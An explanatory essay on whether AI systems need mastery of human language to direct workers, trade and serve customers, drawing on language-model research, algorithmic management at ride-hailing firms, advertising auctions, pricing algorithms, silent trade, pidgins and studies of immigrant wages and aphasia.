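# Do AI Systems Need to Master Language to Do Economically Useful Work with People?

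## What would it mean for an AI system to need language?

Much paid work consists of telling other people what to do, buying from them, selling to them and finding out what they want, which people do mostly by talking and writing. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore asked whether a machine must master human language before it can do such work, or whether it could use something simpler, such as prices, buttons and a few fixed commands. The answer affects how soon and how abruptly AI will change the economy. It also depends on what "need" means, because a system might need language to communicate with people, to learn about the world, or to think, and it could have any one of these needs without the others.

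A manager runs a building site with twenty workers and a crane. In one day, the manager tells the crew which wall to pour first and tells the crane operator where to set down a load. A foreman reports that a delivery was short and asks whether to start anyway. A carpenter proposes a different way of bracing the formwork, and the manager objects, listens, and gives in. A subcontractor wants more money for Saturday. Somebody shouts for everything to stop. The client calls to ask why the stairs are not where she had pictured them. Some of these messages are just a number or a single word. But nobody could have printed the carpenter's proposal on a form in advance, because nobody had thought of it yet.

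Construction sites need less language than one might expect. The University of Oslo's *Polish construction workers use second languages* (2021) describes Tomasz, a Polish worker who directs crane operators in Norway every day. Courses teach workers like him set phrases such as "trolley in" and "trolley out", and to call "halt" instead of "stop", which listeners can confuse with "up". The linguistic analysis behind that account, Urbanik's *Directives in the construction site* (2021), found several unidiomatic features in the worker's Norwegian. He still got the loads where he wanted them, and he systematically varied the form of his directives to mark which stage the job had reached.

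### Mastery, form and function

Language mastery means understanding and producing open-ended human language about as well as a competent adult. "Human language" here means what *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) calls natural language. Natural languages, such as Portuguese and American Sign Language, develop in a community, unlike designed languages such as Python.

Tomasz's case suggests that mastery combines two different things, which Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is knowing a language's grammar and vocabulary. A formally competent English speaker accepts *blick* as a possible word and rejects *bnick*, says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" although the noun nearest the verb is singular, and knows that "a beautiful five days" is fine while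 "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done. It draws on four capacities that are not specific to language: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, situation modelling (keeping track of people, objects and events as a conversation goes on) and social reasoning. An ordinary conversation uses all four. "Put it next to the other one, but not until Piotr's finished" is grammatically simple, but to act on it, the listener has to work out what "it" and "the other one" refer to and what Piotr is doing.

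The evidence for the distinction comes from human brains. A set of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences. These areas do not respond when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Mahowald and colleagues also cite global aphasia, a condition, typically caused by a stroke, that destroys nearly all of a person's language. Some people with severe aphasia still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

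Mahowald and colleagues draw a warning from this about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Listeners tend to infer good thinking from good sentences, and that inference can fail with these systems. In one example, models recognised the correct form of the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", yet could have trouble concluding that if the syntax is better, the semantics is better too. Overall, they judged the models' formal competence in English to be near-human and their functional competence patchy. That judgement describes the models of 2023 and early 2024, and the part about functional competence has become outdated faster.

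Later studies of how models develop during training mostly find that they learn the form of language first. The usual test is BLiMP, which uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the model OLMo 2 through training. The model passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On false-belief tasks, which test whether a reader can follow what a mistaken person believes, it needed at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance, and its results were erratic. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found something similar. A model's internal activity can help predict activity in a human brain, and at some point in training it starts to do so unequally for the left and right halves. This change came between 5 and 13 billion tokens,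 as the model began to write well-formed prose, but scores on school mathematics and common sense did not jump at the same time.

The gap can also be small. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the largest of six small models scored 0.824 on BLiMP and 0.757 on a mix of physical common sense, situation tracking and spotting absurdities. The 0.067 difference is hard to interpret without a human score on the same items. Formal competence is also uneven. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with impressive BLiMP averages are nearly perfect on some grammatical phenomena and significantly below chance on others.

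The main objection is that the distinction fits language models poorly, even if it suits brains. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, grant that making a verb agree with its noun and diagnosing a patient are different tasks, and that a model probably handles them by different mechanisms, but they deny that this makes diagnosis independent of language. Before training, a language model cannot grasp what speakers imply beyond their literal words, and nothing ensures that a network able to handle "Mary loves John" can also handle "John loves Mary". Both abilities appear as the model learns from text. Models also do better on many practical tasks when they write out words to themselves before answering, with no non-linguistic training added. On this view, the functional abilities come largely from language.

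Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five models on ten tasks, half formal and half functional. For each task they isolated the "circuit", meaning the smallest part of the network that reproduces the model's behaviour when the experimenters disable everything else. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, but the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the models contained no single grammar region like the one neuroscientists describe in people. Hanna and colleagues also tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task. The median score was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. All these scores are low, though the formal tasks did cluster apart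 from the functional ones.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mahowald and colleagues accept that people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, and that a model can therefore learn a good deal of it from words. The two sides still disagree about whether a model can gain functional competence from enough language alone or needs something else for part of it. The objection is strong as an account of where the abilities come from, but it is a much weaker argument against using the distinction to decide what to measure. A language model would presumably score higher than Tomasz on a test of Norwegian grammar, but that test would be a poor way to choose a crane signaller.

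### Four channels

A channel is a way for a system and a person to exchange information. We can rank channels by how much the two can convey without having agreed on it beforehand.

1. Prices and signals. One side posts a number, or lights a lamp, and the other side acts or does not. An offer of 400 euros for a Saturday shift takes no grammar at all. A refusal, however, tells the manager almost nothing: perhaps the pay is too low, perhaps the carpenter's daughter is getting married.
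2. Fixed menus and forms. A person picks from a list that somebody wrote in advance, such as "delivery complete, short or damaged". A menu of eight entries carries at most three bits of information per choice (2³ = 8), and whatever its designer failed to foresee ends up under "other".
3. A restricted command language, meaning a small vocabulary with rules for combining the words. The crane phrases belong here. Combination makes this channel much roomier than a menu: 20 verbs, 30 objects and 10 places give 6,000 distinct commands out of 60 terms. All 6,000 are still about matters the designer had in mind.
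4. Open conversation. Either party can raise any subject, ask what the other meant, coin a term, or question the purpose of the job.

The top rung of the ladder is language mastery. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith required that a machine hold spoken conversations of any length, do more than react to prompts, and not make its human partner feel constrained in pursuing his or her purpose in talking. They considered this mastery necessary for artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the full range of human intellect, partly because many of its conceivable uses would involve dealing with people through language. Since they said "many" uses and not all, their argument is compatible with a great deal of valuable business taking place on the lower rungs.

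A manager can also reach a higher rung through an interpreter. *Building bridges* (Fellows, Phua and Tutt, 2022) studied bilingual migrant workers who interpret informally on construction sites. It found that they also use gestures, pictures and technology, and often mediate between the parties as well as translate. *Trajectory of a language broker* (2019), a case study of Tomasz's career, notes that workers with the right languages become valuable on Norwegian sites for this reason. An AI system could likewise use borrowed language, supplied by a separate model or a human intermediary.

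### Directing, trading, serving

The question concerns three kinds of work. Directing workers means deciding what another person does next, getting them to do it, and finding out whether they did it. Trading means agreeing on terms with someone who is free to refuse. Serving customers means finding out what people want and supplying it.

Management, trade and service require different amounts of communication because the missing information is held by different people. A manager knows the plan, but the worker is the one who can see that the ground is soft, so each has information the other needs. A trade can be agreed with a single number, such as a price. Service can require a conversation, because a customer often cannot say what she wants until someone asks the right question, but a vending machine serves customers without one. How much language a job requires therefore depends more on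 its details than on which of these categories it belongs to.

AI researchers use the word "task" more narrowly. Serrano and colleagues explain that a task in this sense consists of example inputs paired with desirable outputs, plus a method of scoring. BLiMP fits this definition, but running a building site does not. A high score on BLiMP is good evidence about a system's grammar and very indirect evidence about whether it could run a building site.

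### Three needs

The claim that a system "needs language" to run the site could mean that it needs words to think with, text to learn from, or a way to talk to the crew. Invented examples show how each need could arise without the others.

A scheduling program can compute the order of a crane's lifts for the day from load tables and sensor readings, without using sentences in the calculation or having learned anything from books. But it still needs a way to tell the crane operator what to lift. Severe aphasia is roughly the reverse case, in which people lose the ability to communicate through language but keep much of their ability to think. How much they keep is disputed. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning and had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

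Suppose engineers build a controller for the heaters that keep a fresh concrete slab warm. They might train it on decades of written site reports, from which it could learn how cold and damp affect concrete. The controller outputs only a temperature, so it needs language as a source of knowledge but not as a way to communicate with people.

The need for language as a medium of thought is harder to isolate. Lupyan and colleagues note that people who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a numerate society. A robot might learn its way around the storage yard by driving through it, and keep a tally in number words so as not to lose count of the scaffold tubes. No person ever reads the tally, but the robot must have got the number words from somewhere. Lupyan and colleagues would say that a vocabulary is a stock of abstractions that earlier people worked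 out, so a system that thinks with those words also takes in some of those people's knowledge.

Current language models use language in three ways. They learn from text, they often do better when they reason in words before answering, and people communicate with them by typing or speaking. Their success therefore does not show which of these uses matters most, or whether a system built differently would need them.

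### From speed to contribution

The question was at first largely about speed, and it came up in the debate over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to very large effects on the world. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his range for the step from human-level to radically superhuman machines as decades or centuries if it is slow and minutes to days if it is fast. If engineers had built a system that was very good at planning and design but could not talk, it might have earned little and attracted little notice, because it could not hire, instruct or haggle. Computers can already send personalised messages to millions of people at once, so once the system acquired language, it might go from economically marginal to useful almost everywhere in a short time. This argument requires that language come late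 and that simpler forms of communication, such as prices and menus, be of little use. If those are enough for most of the work, the system would already have been economically useful before it acquired language.

AI systems learned language earlier than expected. In January 2019, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published Bates (2019), *Is language the ultimate frontier of AI research?*, whose subheading described language as "particularly difficult for AI to learn". By 2025, Lupyan and colleagues were writing that nobody could reliably tell the best models' text from a person's. They also observed that AI researchers had long treated language as a problem for a sufficiently intelligent system to solve, and had seldom considered it as a way of making a system intelligent. Current models converse fluently on almost any subject, so we now also need to ask how language contributed to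 their other abilities, and what else a fluent system needs to get a wall built.

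## How do systems that cannot converse already direct and trade with people?

Software that cannot hold a conversation has directed paid work for years. Researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, price, monitor or rate people's work. Ride-hailing is its best-known form. According to Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), millions of people rely on the company's app to earn money. On an ordinary trip, no manager speaks to the driver. Other programs sell advertising space or set prices, exchanging little more than numbers with the people involved.

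### One ride, from request to rating

Suppose two passengers request cars within seconds of each other and two drivers are free. The simplest rule sends the nearest car to the first passenger and the other car to the second. In the example in Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the first passenger then waits two minutes and the second waits nine, for a total of eleven. If the software holds both requests for a few seconds and considers them together, it can send each passenger a car four minutes away, which reduces the total to eight.

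Matching drivers with passengers depends on more than waiting time, because a driver may ignore the offer and either party may cancel later. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry usually deals with this. At fixed intervals, the system collects the open requests and free drivers and discards pairs that break rules on distance or service area. For each remaining pair, a model predicts how likely the driver is to accept and how likely each party is to cancel afterwards. A formula written by engineers combines these predictions with pickup time and revenue into a score. A matching algorithm then chooses the combination of pairs with the highest total score, without using any driver or passenger twice. If a driver has an 80% chance of accepting, and the two later cancellation risks are 10% and 5%, the pair has about a 68% chance of completing a trip (0.8 × 0.9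 × 0.95). A driver slightly further away who nearly always accepts may be a better choice.

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, replaced these steps with a single neural network. Like a language model, it builds its output one piece at a time, but the pieces are pairs of drivers and passengers. For 14 days in three cities, the company alternated between the new system and the old one every hour. The new system raised the completion rate by 3.86% and drivers' income by 2.99%, and it cut the average pickup time by 1.84%. At the American company Lyft, a matching algorithm that learns in real time brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023). Both companies got these gains by changing how they matched drivers with passengers, not by communicating better with drivers.

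The chosen driver then sees an offer on a phone. An example in Uber's guide to its Driver app shows $12.15 for a four-minute trip, with the pickup three minutes away, a star rating of 4.95 and a button marked "Accept". The offer expires after a short time. Of the four channels, this combines a price with a very short menu, and the driver's answer is one bit of information. Uber rarely needs to know why a driver refused, because it can offer the trip to somebody else. But it does calculate each driver's acceptance rate over the last 100 such offers, and a high rate may bring a better status and more rewards.

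After that, the app gives turn-by-turn directions. The driver swipes once to start the trip and once to complete it, and can report trouble on the road by choosing one of six icons, such as a traffic jam or a hazard. The phone automatically collects much of the information a foreman would have to ask for. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* describes using phone sensors to detect serious speeding, GPS estimates to spot deliveries that take suspiciously long, and a new photograph to check that the right person is driving. On an uneventful trip, the driver deliberately communicates with the company only through a few taps and swipes.

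Finally, the passenger gives the driver between one and five stars. Uber's *How star ratings work* explains that a driver's score is the average of the last 500 ratings. In Minneapolis–St Paul, according to slides from Uber (2023), drivers had to keep that average at 4.5 or above. A driver who otherwise received only fives could therefore get 62 one-star ratings out of 500 and still average 4.504, but a 63rd would lower the average to 4.496. Drivers below the minimum can lose access to part or all of the platform.

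A passenger might give an Uber driver one star because the driver was rude or because a bridge was closed. Uber does not count low ratings that result from traffic, so it needs to know the reason for the rating, and the app may ask for more feedback after any rating below five stars.

### Pay without negotiation

The offer also sets the driver's pay. Uber drivers in the UK used to receive the passenger's fare, which depended on time and distance, minus a commission of 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately. Uber's *More choice on trip requests* lists demand at the destination among the factors that can change the upfront fares drivers see.

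*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how pay changed after dynamic pricing was introduced, using the records of 258 UK drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers assembled the records with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of their own data. Average hourly pay for all the time drivers were logged in and available fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

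Uber's median cut rose from 25% to 29%. Its mean cut stayed at 25%, because Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. Pay also became harder to predict. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on 2021 trips, and it explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average. By 2024 pay patterns had stabilized, and a model trained on the previous year's trips worked well again.

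The drivers in this study volunteered their data and may have had more complaints than most. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. The study is therefore better evidence that pay fell than that dynamic pricing caused the fall.

Uber's example shows that a company can overhaul the pay of a large workforce through a channel that carries little besides a number. A driver can decline an offer of £9, but cannot reply that £11 would do or ask what the passenger paid. Uber stopped listing passengers' fares in drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers about them, although since the end of 2024 it has shown drivers its average cut for the week. One driver wondered whether the offers had stopped coming because he had just rejected two. A system that could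 converse might answer such questions, unless its owner told it not to.

### Warehouses and ordinary firms

A warehouse is an easier place for this kind of direction because its owner decides where everything goes. Typically, a worker carries a scanner that displays a shelf location and a quantity. She walks there and scans the shelf and the item, and the next location appears. The scan confirms that she has picked the right item, and the time between scans shows how fast she is working. If the shelf is empty, she presses a button for a missing item, but she goes to find a supervisor about a problem that has no button, such as a leaking drum.

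Many other workplaces now use software of this sort. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey, published in 2025, of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 kinds of tool, including ones that allocate tasks, measure work speed and set targets. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. Among the European firms, 69% used tools that instruct workers and 35% used tools that evaluate them.

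These figures overstate how many people work for a machine. The definition covers software that only collects data, and it includes software without AI, such as a program that draws up the weekly rota. One of the 15 tools also deals with language, because it monitors the content or tone of calls and emails. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), concluded that most current applications help human managers and do not fully automate their decisions. In the OECD survey, 32% of managers reported a greater need for social skills such as active listening and resolving conflicts. We would expect this if the software took over routine instructions and left difficult conversations to managers.

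### Trading in numbers

In advertising auctions, software completes trades without discussing anything. Advertisers first fill in a form with the audience they want, their budget and perhaps the most they will pay for a click. When somebody opens an app, the software predicts the probability that the person will click on each advertisement and multiplies it by that advertiser's bid. The numbers below are invented.

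| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Expected value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle shop | €2.00 | 1.0% | 2.0 cents |
| Game maker | €0.80 | 2.0% | 1.6 cents |
| Bank | €5.00 | 0.3% | 1.5 cents |

The bicycle shop wins, although the bank bid more than twice as much. Under one common rule, the winner pays only if the person clicks, and then only the amount needed to match the runner-up, here 1.6 cents ÷ 1% = €1.60. Actual platforms' rules vary and include other factors.

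Automated ranking brings in a great deal of money. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Q3 Revenue Rises 26% To USD 64.6 Billion* (2026). That was nearly 98% of its revenue. Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher (Meta, 2026). The business uses plenty of language, since people, and increasingly language models, write the advertisements, but the software that allocates the space doesn't need to negotiate with anyone.

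Traders can be much simpler than Meta's ranking models. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices at the same time, and they trade when a bid meets an ask. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders with programs that submitted random bids and asking prices. The only constraint was that no buyer could pay more than the item was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. That was enough to bring the market's efficiency, meaning the traders' total gains as a share of the largest gains possible, close to 100%.

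A small example shows how random bids can do so well. Two buyers value an item at 10 and 7, and two sellers have costs of 4 and 8. The best result is for the first buyer to trade with the first seller, for a gain of 10 − 4 = 6, and for nobody else to trade. If chance instead pairs the buyer at 10 with the seller at 8 and the buyer at 7 with the seller at 4, the gains are 2 + 3 = 5, or 83% of the maximum. This is the worst possible result as long as trading continues until no permitted trade is left.

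Traders with no intelligence did well mainly because of the rules of the auction, which people had designed. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the result and found that it depends crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading procedure.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that do learn, and asked whether they would come to charge high prices without communicating. In the basic version, two simulated firms sell competing products. In each round, each program picks one of 15 prices, and the only thing it can take into account is what both firms charged in the round before. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 combinations of situation and price. For each combination the program stores a number,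 Q, which estimates the long-run profit from choosing that price in that situation. After each round it updates the Q it has just tried:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The programs start by choosing prices at random, then more and more often choose the price with the highest Q.

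Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what the two firms would earn as a monopoly. Across the settings they tried, the programs reached between 70% and 90%. If competition would give each firm a profit of 100 and monopoly would give it 150, the programs earned between 135 and 145. They kept profits this high without communicating, by punishing price cuts. When one program cut its price, the other responded with a period of low prices, and then both gradually raised them again. When the experimenters gave future profits little weight (δ = 0.35), the threat of punishment deterred price cuts much less, and profits fell to 16% on the same scale.

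This was a simulation, and the learning was slow. At mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which would take a shop that changed its prices every minute more than a year and a half, though prices began to rise much earlier. The programs also set only the price. Conversational bargaining is a different problem because the parties can also change what they are trading.

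### Who wrote the menu?

The main objection to the claim that AI does not need language for economic work is that people supplied the language in advance. Uber's rules for drivers fill many screens. Drivers may not submit a photo of a photo for an identity check, or mark an order as delivered well after handing it over. People presumably wrote those rules after drivers had done these things. The accept button also depends on a contract, licensing law and someone having taught the driver to drive.

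Drivers and couriers can also read messages that the software doesn't need to understand. A customer may leave a note in the app asking the courier to use the side gate because the bell is broken, and the software only has to pass it on. Uber lists failing to check such notes among couriers' common missteps.

The trading systems had similar help. Gode and Sunder ruled out trades at a loss. Calvano and colleagues chose the 15 prices and wrote the formula for learning from them. The prices ran from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

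The objection shows that people could not have created a business like Uber without language, but not that the dispatching software needs any, because people write a menu once and the software can keep reusing it. Suppose that writing the rules and designing the screens took 100,000 hours, and that the system then arranged a billion trips. That would be about a third of a second of work per trip. A contractor who wrote a complete set of menus for one building could use them for only that job, and would probably find it quicker to talk.

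Companies build menu-driven systems where they expect menus to work, so the success of those systems is weak evidence that menus would work in jobs for which nobody has built one.

### What the software leaves to people

The companies keep people, or at least a way to reach them, for whatever the menus do not cover. A courier with a flat tyre contacts Uber's support team. A driver who cannot find a passenger taps a phone icon, and the two sort it out by talking. Fraud specialists review suspicious accounts. Somebody also has to work out what a new kind of job involves and write the instructions before anyone can offer it through the app.

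Disputes need the most language. When a passenger reports unsafe driving, the driver can often see the report, write an account of what happened and attach recordings. Uber promises that a person will evaluate every appeal from a driver who loses access to the app. In Washington State, a company that deactivates a driver must explain that the driver may have a right to appeal, with representation from an outside body, according to the Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*.

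Disputes are hard to handle through a menu of fixed options because the facts are in doubt and each side has its own account. "The passenger grabbed the wheel" might fit under "passenger behaviour", but the reviewer will also want to know what happened just before. AI managers that can talk could take over some of these conversations, but that would not settle who is accountable for a bad decision. Managers in the OECD survey reported unclear accountability more often than any other concern, at 28%.

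### Work that fits a fixed menu

A fixed menu suits a job when people can list the possible instructions beforehand, workers already know how to carry them out, and a sensor, a scan or a customer can check the result. The job also has to recur often enough to justify the effort of writing the menu. It helps if a refusal causes little trouble, as when another driver is two streets away. Rides, parcel deliveries, warehouse picking, the sale of advertising space, and trade in standard goods with many buyers and sellers usually meet these conditions.

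On the building site, lifting known loads with a crane and ordering more cement come close to being tasks that can be listed in advance. Dealing with the carpenter's new way of bracing the formwork or the client's complaint about her stairs does not. Many jobs contain both kinds of work, so a system without language could take over part of a manager's day well before it could take over the manager's job. The size of that part depends on how often something happens that nobody listed.

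## What do human trade and work show about how much language is needed?

People who can't easily talk to one another provide evidence about work that no company has yet reduced to choosing from a menu. Traders have dealt across language barriers for centuries, migrants take jobs in languages they half know, and a stroke can suddenly take away a worker's language. These are natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than a researcher vary how much language people can use. Other things usually vary too, so their effects are hard to separate from the effect of language.

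### Barter without words

The oldest account of trade without language, about 2,500 years old, is a Carthaginian story that Herodotus retells in *Histories* (Godley's 1920 translation). On a coast beyond the Strait of Gibraltar, sailors lay out their cargo on the beach, go back to their ships and light a smoky fire. The local people come down, put gold beside the goods and withdraw. If the sailors think the gold is a fair price, they take it and leave. If not, they wait on board until the local people add more, and according to Herodotus, neither side cheats.

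This is the simplest of the four channels because it carries only a price, but it runs for several rounds, so the traders can haggle, unlike a driver with an "Accept" button. In a nineteenth-century account from Sumatra, the haggling worked in reverse. Malay traders and the forest-dwelling Kubu announced themselves by beating gongs, and Kubu who disliked an offer removed some of their own produce until the two sides matched.

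Much of this may never have happened. Moraes Farias (1974), in *Silent Trade*, reviewed the West African reports and found the evidence weak. Woodburn (2016), in *Silent trade with outsiders*, summarises the argument that later writers borrowed the story from earlier ones and mixed it with facts about trade through brokers. If that is right, the gold trade depended on the language skills of brokers, whose job was to deal with both sides.

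Woodburn, an anthropologist, collected reports of silent trade between hunter-gatherers and their farming neighbours, and found hardly any eyewitnesses among the sources. The Bacwa of Central Africa denied ever having traded this way. He still thought some of the reports were probably accurate, because they tend to concern weak groups with good reason to fear that their neighbours might enslave them. Fear also explains the silence better than a language barrier does. The Veddas of Sri Lanka, for example, supposedly traded silently with blacksmiths but spoke the same language as the people around them.

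Even on a generous reading, silent barter was limited. Woodburn points out that a silent trader has no easy way to show what he wants and must choose from whatever the other side brings, so the goods had to be few and simple. He knew of one exception. A Vedda who needed arrows would reportedly hang meat in a smith's shop at night, next to a leaf cut to the shape he wanted. The leaf specified the arrow better than most sentences would, but he could not have used it to tell the smith that last month's arrows had snapped.

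### A few hundred words

Pidgins, simplified languages that develop between groups with no language in common, are much better documented. Russian merchants and Norwegian fishermen used one called Russenorsk along the Arctic coast of Norway, mostly to trade flour and grain for fish. According to Tereszkiewicz (2023), it was used for 141 years, and the two sides were social equals. The surviving texts contain roughly 400 words, but about half of these occur only once, so perhaps 150 to 200 were in regular use.

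The grammar was equally small. *Smotrom tvoja på ander drogoj verden!* (Tikhonov, Shteiner and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to study the pidgin, describes nouns without number or case and verbs without tense. One preposition, *på*, could mean "in", "on", "to", "of" and several others. To make sure they were understood, speakers sometimes used two synonyms together, as in *stari gammel* ("old old"), which pairs a Russian word with a Norwegian one.

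*On Russenorsk* (Kortlandt, 2000) translates a recorded conversation that shows how much bargaining was possible in this trade pidgin. A Norwegian offers fish, and a Russian invites him aboard for tea and asks for five poods of pollack (a pood is about 16 kilograms) for one pood of flour. The Norwegian swears and demands a better price in ordinary Norwegian, which the Russian does not understand, so the Norwegian switches to a few Russian words, "expensive" and "goodbye". The Russian comes down to four and a half, but the Norwegian wants four. The Russian protests that flour is very expensive in Russia this year, and the Norwegian calls him a liar. After one more threat to leave, they settle on four.

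The Norwegian ended up paying 20% less fish for his flour, using a vocabulary smaller than many two-year-olds have. He and the Russian exchanged a reason, an accusation and a conditional offer, which could not be expressed by a price or menu. But both men also had complete languages to draw on. Kortlandt argues that the Norwegian mostly spoke his own language with some Russian expressions mixed in, while the Russian simplified his and kept switching to Norwegian. Russenorsk also lost standing from about 1850, when Norwegian merchants began to learn proper Russian, presumably because a few hundred words were not enough for everything they wanted to do.

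Chinook Jargon, the trade language of the Pacific Northwest of North America, shows the limits of a small vocabulary. It never had more than 800 words, according to Canadian Mysteries' *Chinook Jargon*, yet people also used it in courts and land negotiations. In the 1850s Isaac Stevens, governor of Washington Territory, used it to conduct treaty councils in which tribes were giving up land permanently and keeping certain rights, such as fishing. An account reproduced in Voices of the PNW's *Treaty Making* puts the Jargon's vocabulary at 300 to 500 words, a tenth the size of the vocabularies of the tribes' own Salish languages. A translator who later tried to put part of one treaty into the Jargon for a school play reports in Tenas Wawa's *Chinook Jargon Notes* that the language is reasonable for trade and storytelling, but that translating the treaty was extremely difficult.

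A federal court reached a similar view in 1974, when it found that the Jargon could convey the general meaning of the treaties but not their precise legal effects. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court was still deciding whether the tribes had kept only a chance to try to catch fish or a right to a share of each run, and it ruled that they had kept a right to a share. *Did Chinook Jargon 'pish' = all marine creatures?* (2017) discusses a more recent case, which depended on whether a tribe that had reserved its "fish" had also reserved its sea mammals.

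The Jargon was only part of the problem. Lawyers also fight over contracts that both sides wrote in fluent English, and Voices of the PNW suggests that Stevens chose the Jargon because he did not want the tribes to understand too much. But when men trade pollack for flour, the fish is on the deck and the flour is in the hold, so each man can see what he is getting, and the deal is over in an hour. A treaty concerns things that nobody can point to, such as what one's grandchildren may do on a river that someone else owns. Buying cement for the building site is like the pollack trade, while agreeing on who pays if the wall cracks in six years is more like the treaty.

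### What better English is worth

Immigrants who speak the local language well earn more, but this alone does not show that language raises pay, because quick or ambitious people may both learn English faster and earn more. Bleakley and Chin (2004), in *Language Skills and Earnings*, addressed this problem by studying people who had moved to the United States as children. Young children learn a new language more easily than teenagers do, and children do not choose when their parents emigrate.

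Age at arrival affects more than a child's English, however, since a child who comes at five also gets more years of American schooling and more time to settle in. To account for this, Bleakley and Chin used immigrants from English-speaking countries as a comparison. For example, if one Jamaican arrived at five and another at fifteen, any gap between their wages reflects the effects of arriving late other than language, because both already spoke English. Subtracting that gap from the gap between two Mexicans who arrived at the same ages leaves an estimate of the effect of language.

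The data came from the 1990 census, which asked people to rate their spoken English on a scale that Bleakley and Chin coded from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very well"). After the subtraction, arriving by the age of 11 raised English by 0.3124 of a step and the logarithm of wages by 0.1221. The effect of one whole step is the ratio of the two:

0.1221 ÷ 0.3124 ≈ 0.39

A fuller model, which controlled for each age of arrival and each country of birth, estimated a gain in log wages of 0.33 per step in English score. Bleakley and Chin read this as 33% more pay per step, although the exact conversion is about 40%. A simple comparison of wages and English scores gave only 22%, probably because people rate their own English inaccurately, which hides part of the relationship. *The Effects of Language Skills on Economic Assimilation* reports the same pattern in other studies.

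The most serious rival explanation is that non-English-speaking countries were generally poorer, and children from poor countries may find a late move harder for reasons unrelated to language. Bleakley and Chin tested this by comparing only Caribbean immigrants, and separately by allowing for income and school quality in the country of origin. The estimate stayed at around 30% or above.

About 90% of the effect of English on wages came through education. One step up in English added roughly four years of schooling, and after Bleakley and Chin accounted for the value of that schooling, the remaining effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any benefit from talking to customers and colleagues would have to be part of that remaining 10%, so in this study English raised wages mainly by helping people learn and at most slightly by helping them communicate at work.

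That may understate how much communication matters. A longer education leads to jobs in law, sales or management, where people talk all day, and crediting the whole wage to schooling doesn't show whether they could have done those jobs with poor English. The study also covers a narrow range of language ability. Arriving young mostly moved people from speaking English "well" to speaking it "very well", and nearly all of them were presumably fluent in another language. The study therefore provides little evidence about workers with no usable language at all.

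### Work after a stroke

Aphasia, the loss of some or all of one's language, comes closer to that case. *Aphasia and return to work in younger stroke survivors* (Graham, Pereira and Teasell, 2011) reviewed studies of people who had strokes while they were of working age. About 28% of those with aphasia went back to work, compared with a figure of about 45% for stroke survivors.

The difference probably overstates the effect of language. Aphasia usually follows damage to the left side of the brain, which also controls the right hand, and a stroke large enough to disrupt speech often causes weakness or fatigue too. Comparing people with equally large strokes on opposite sides of the brain would help, but damage to the right side causes other problems, such as poor attention.

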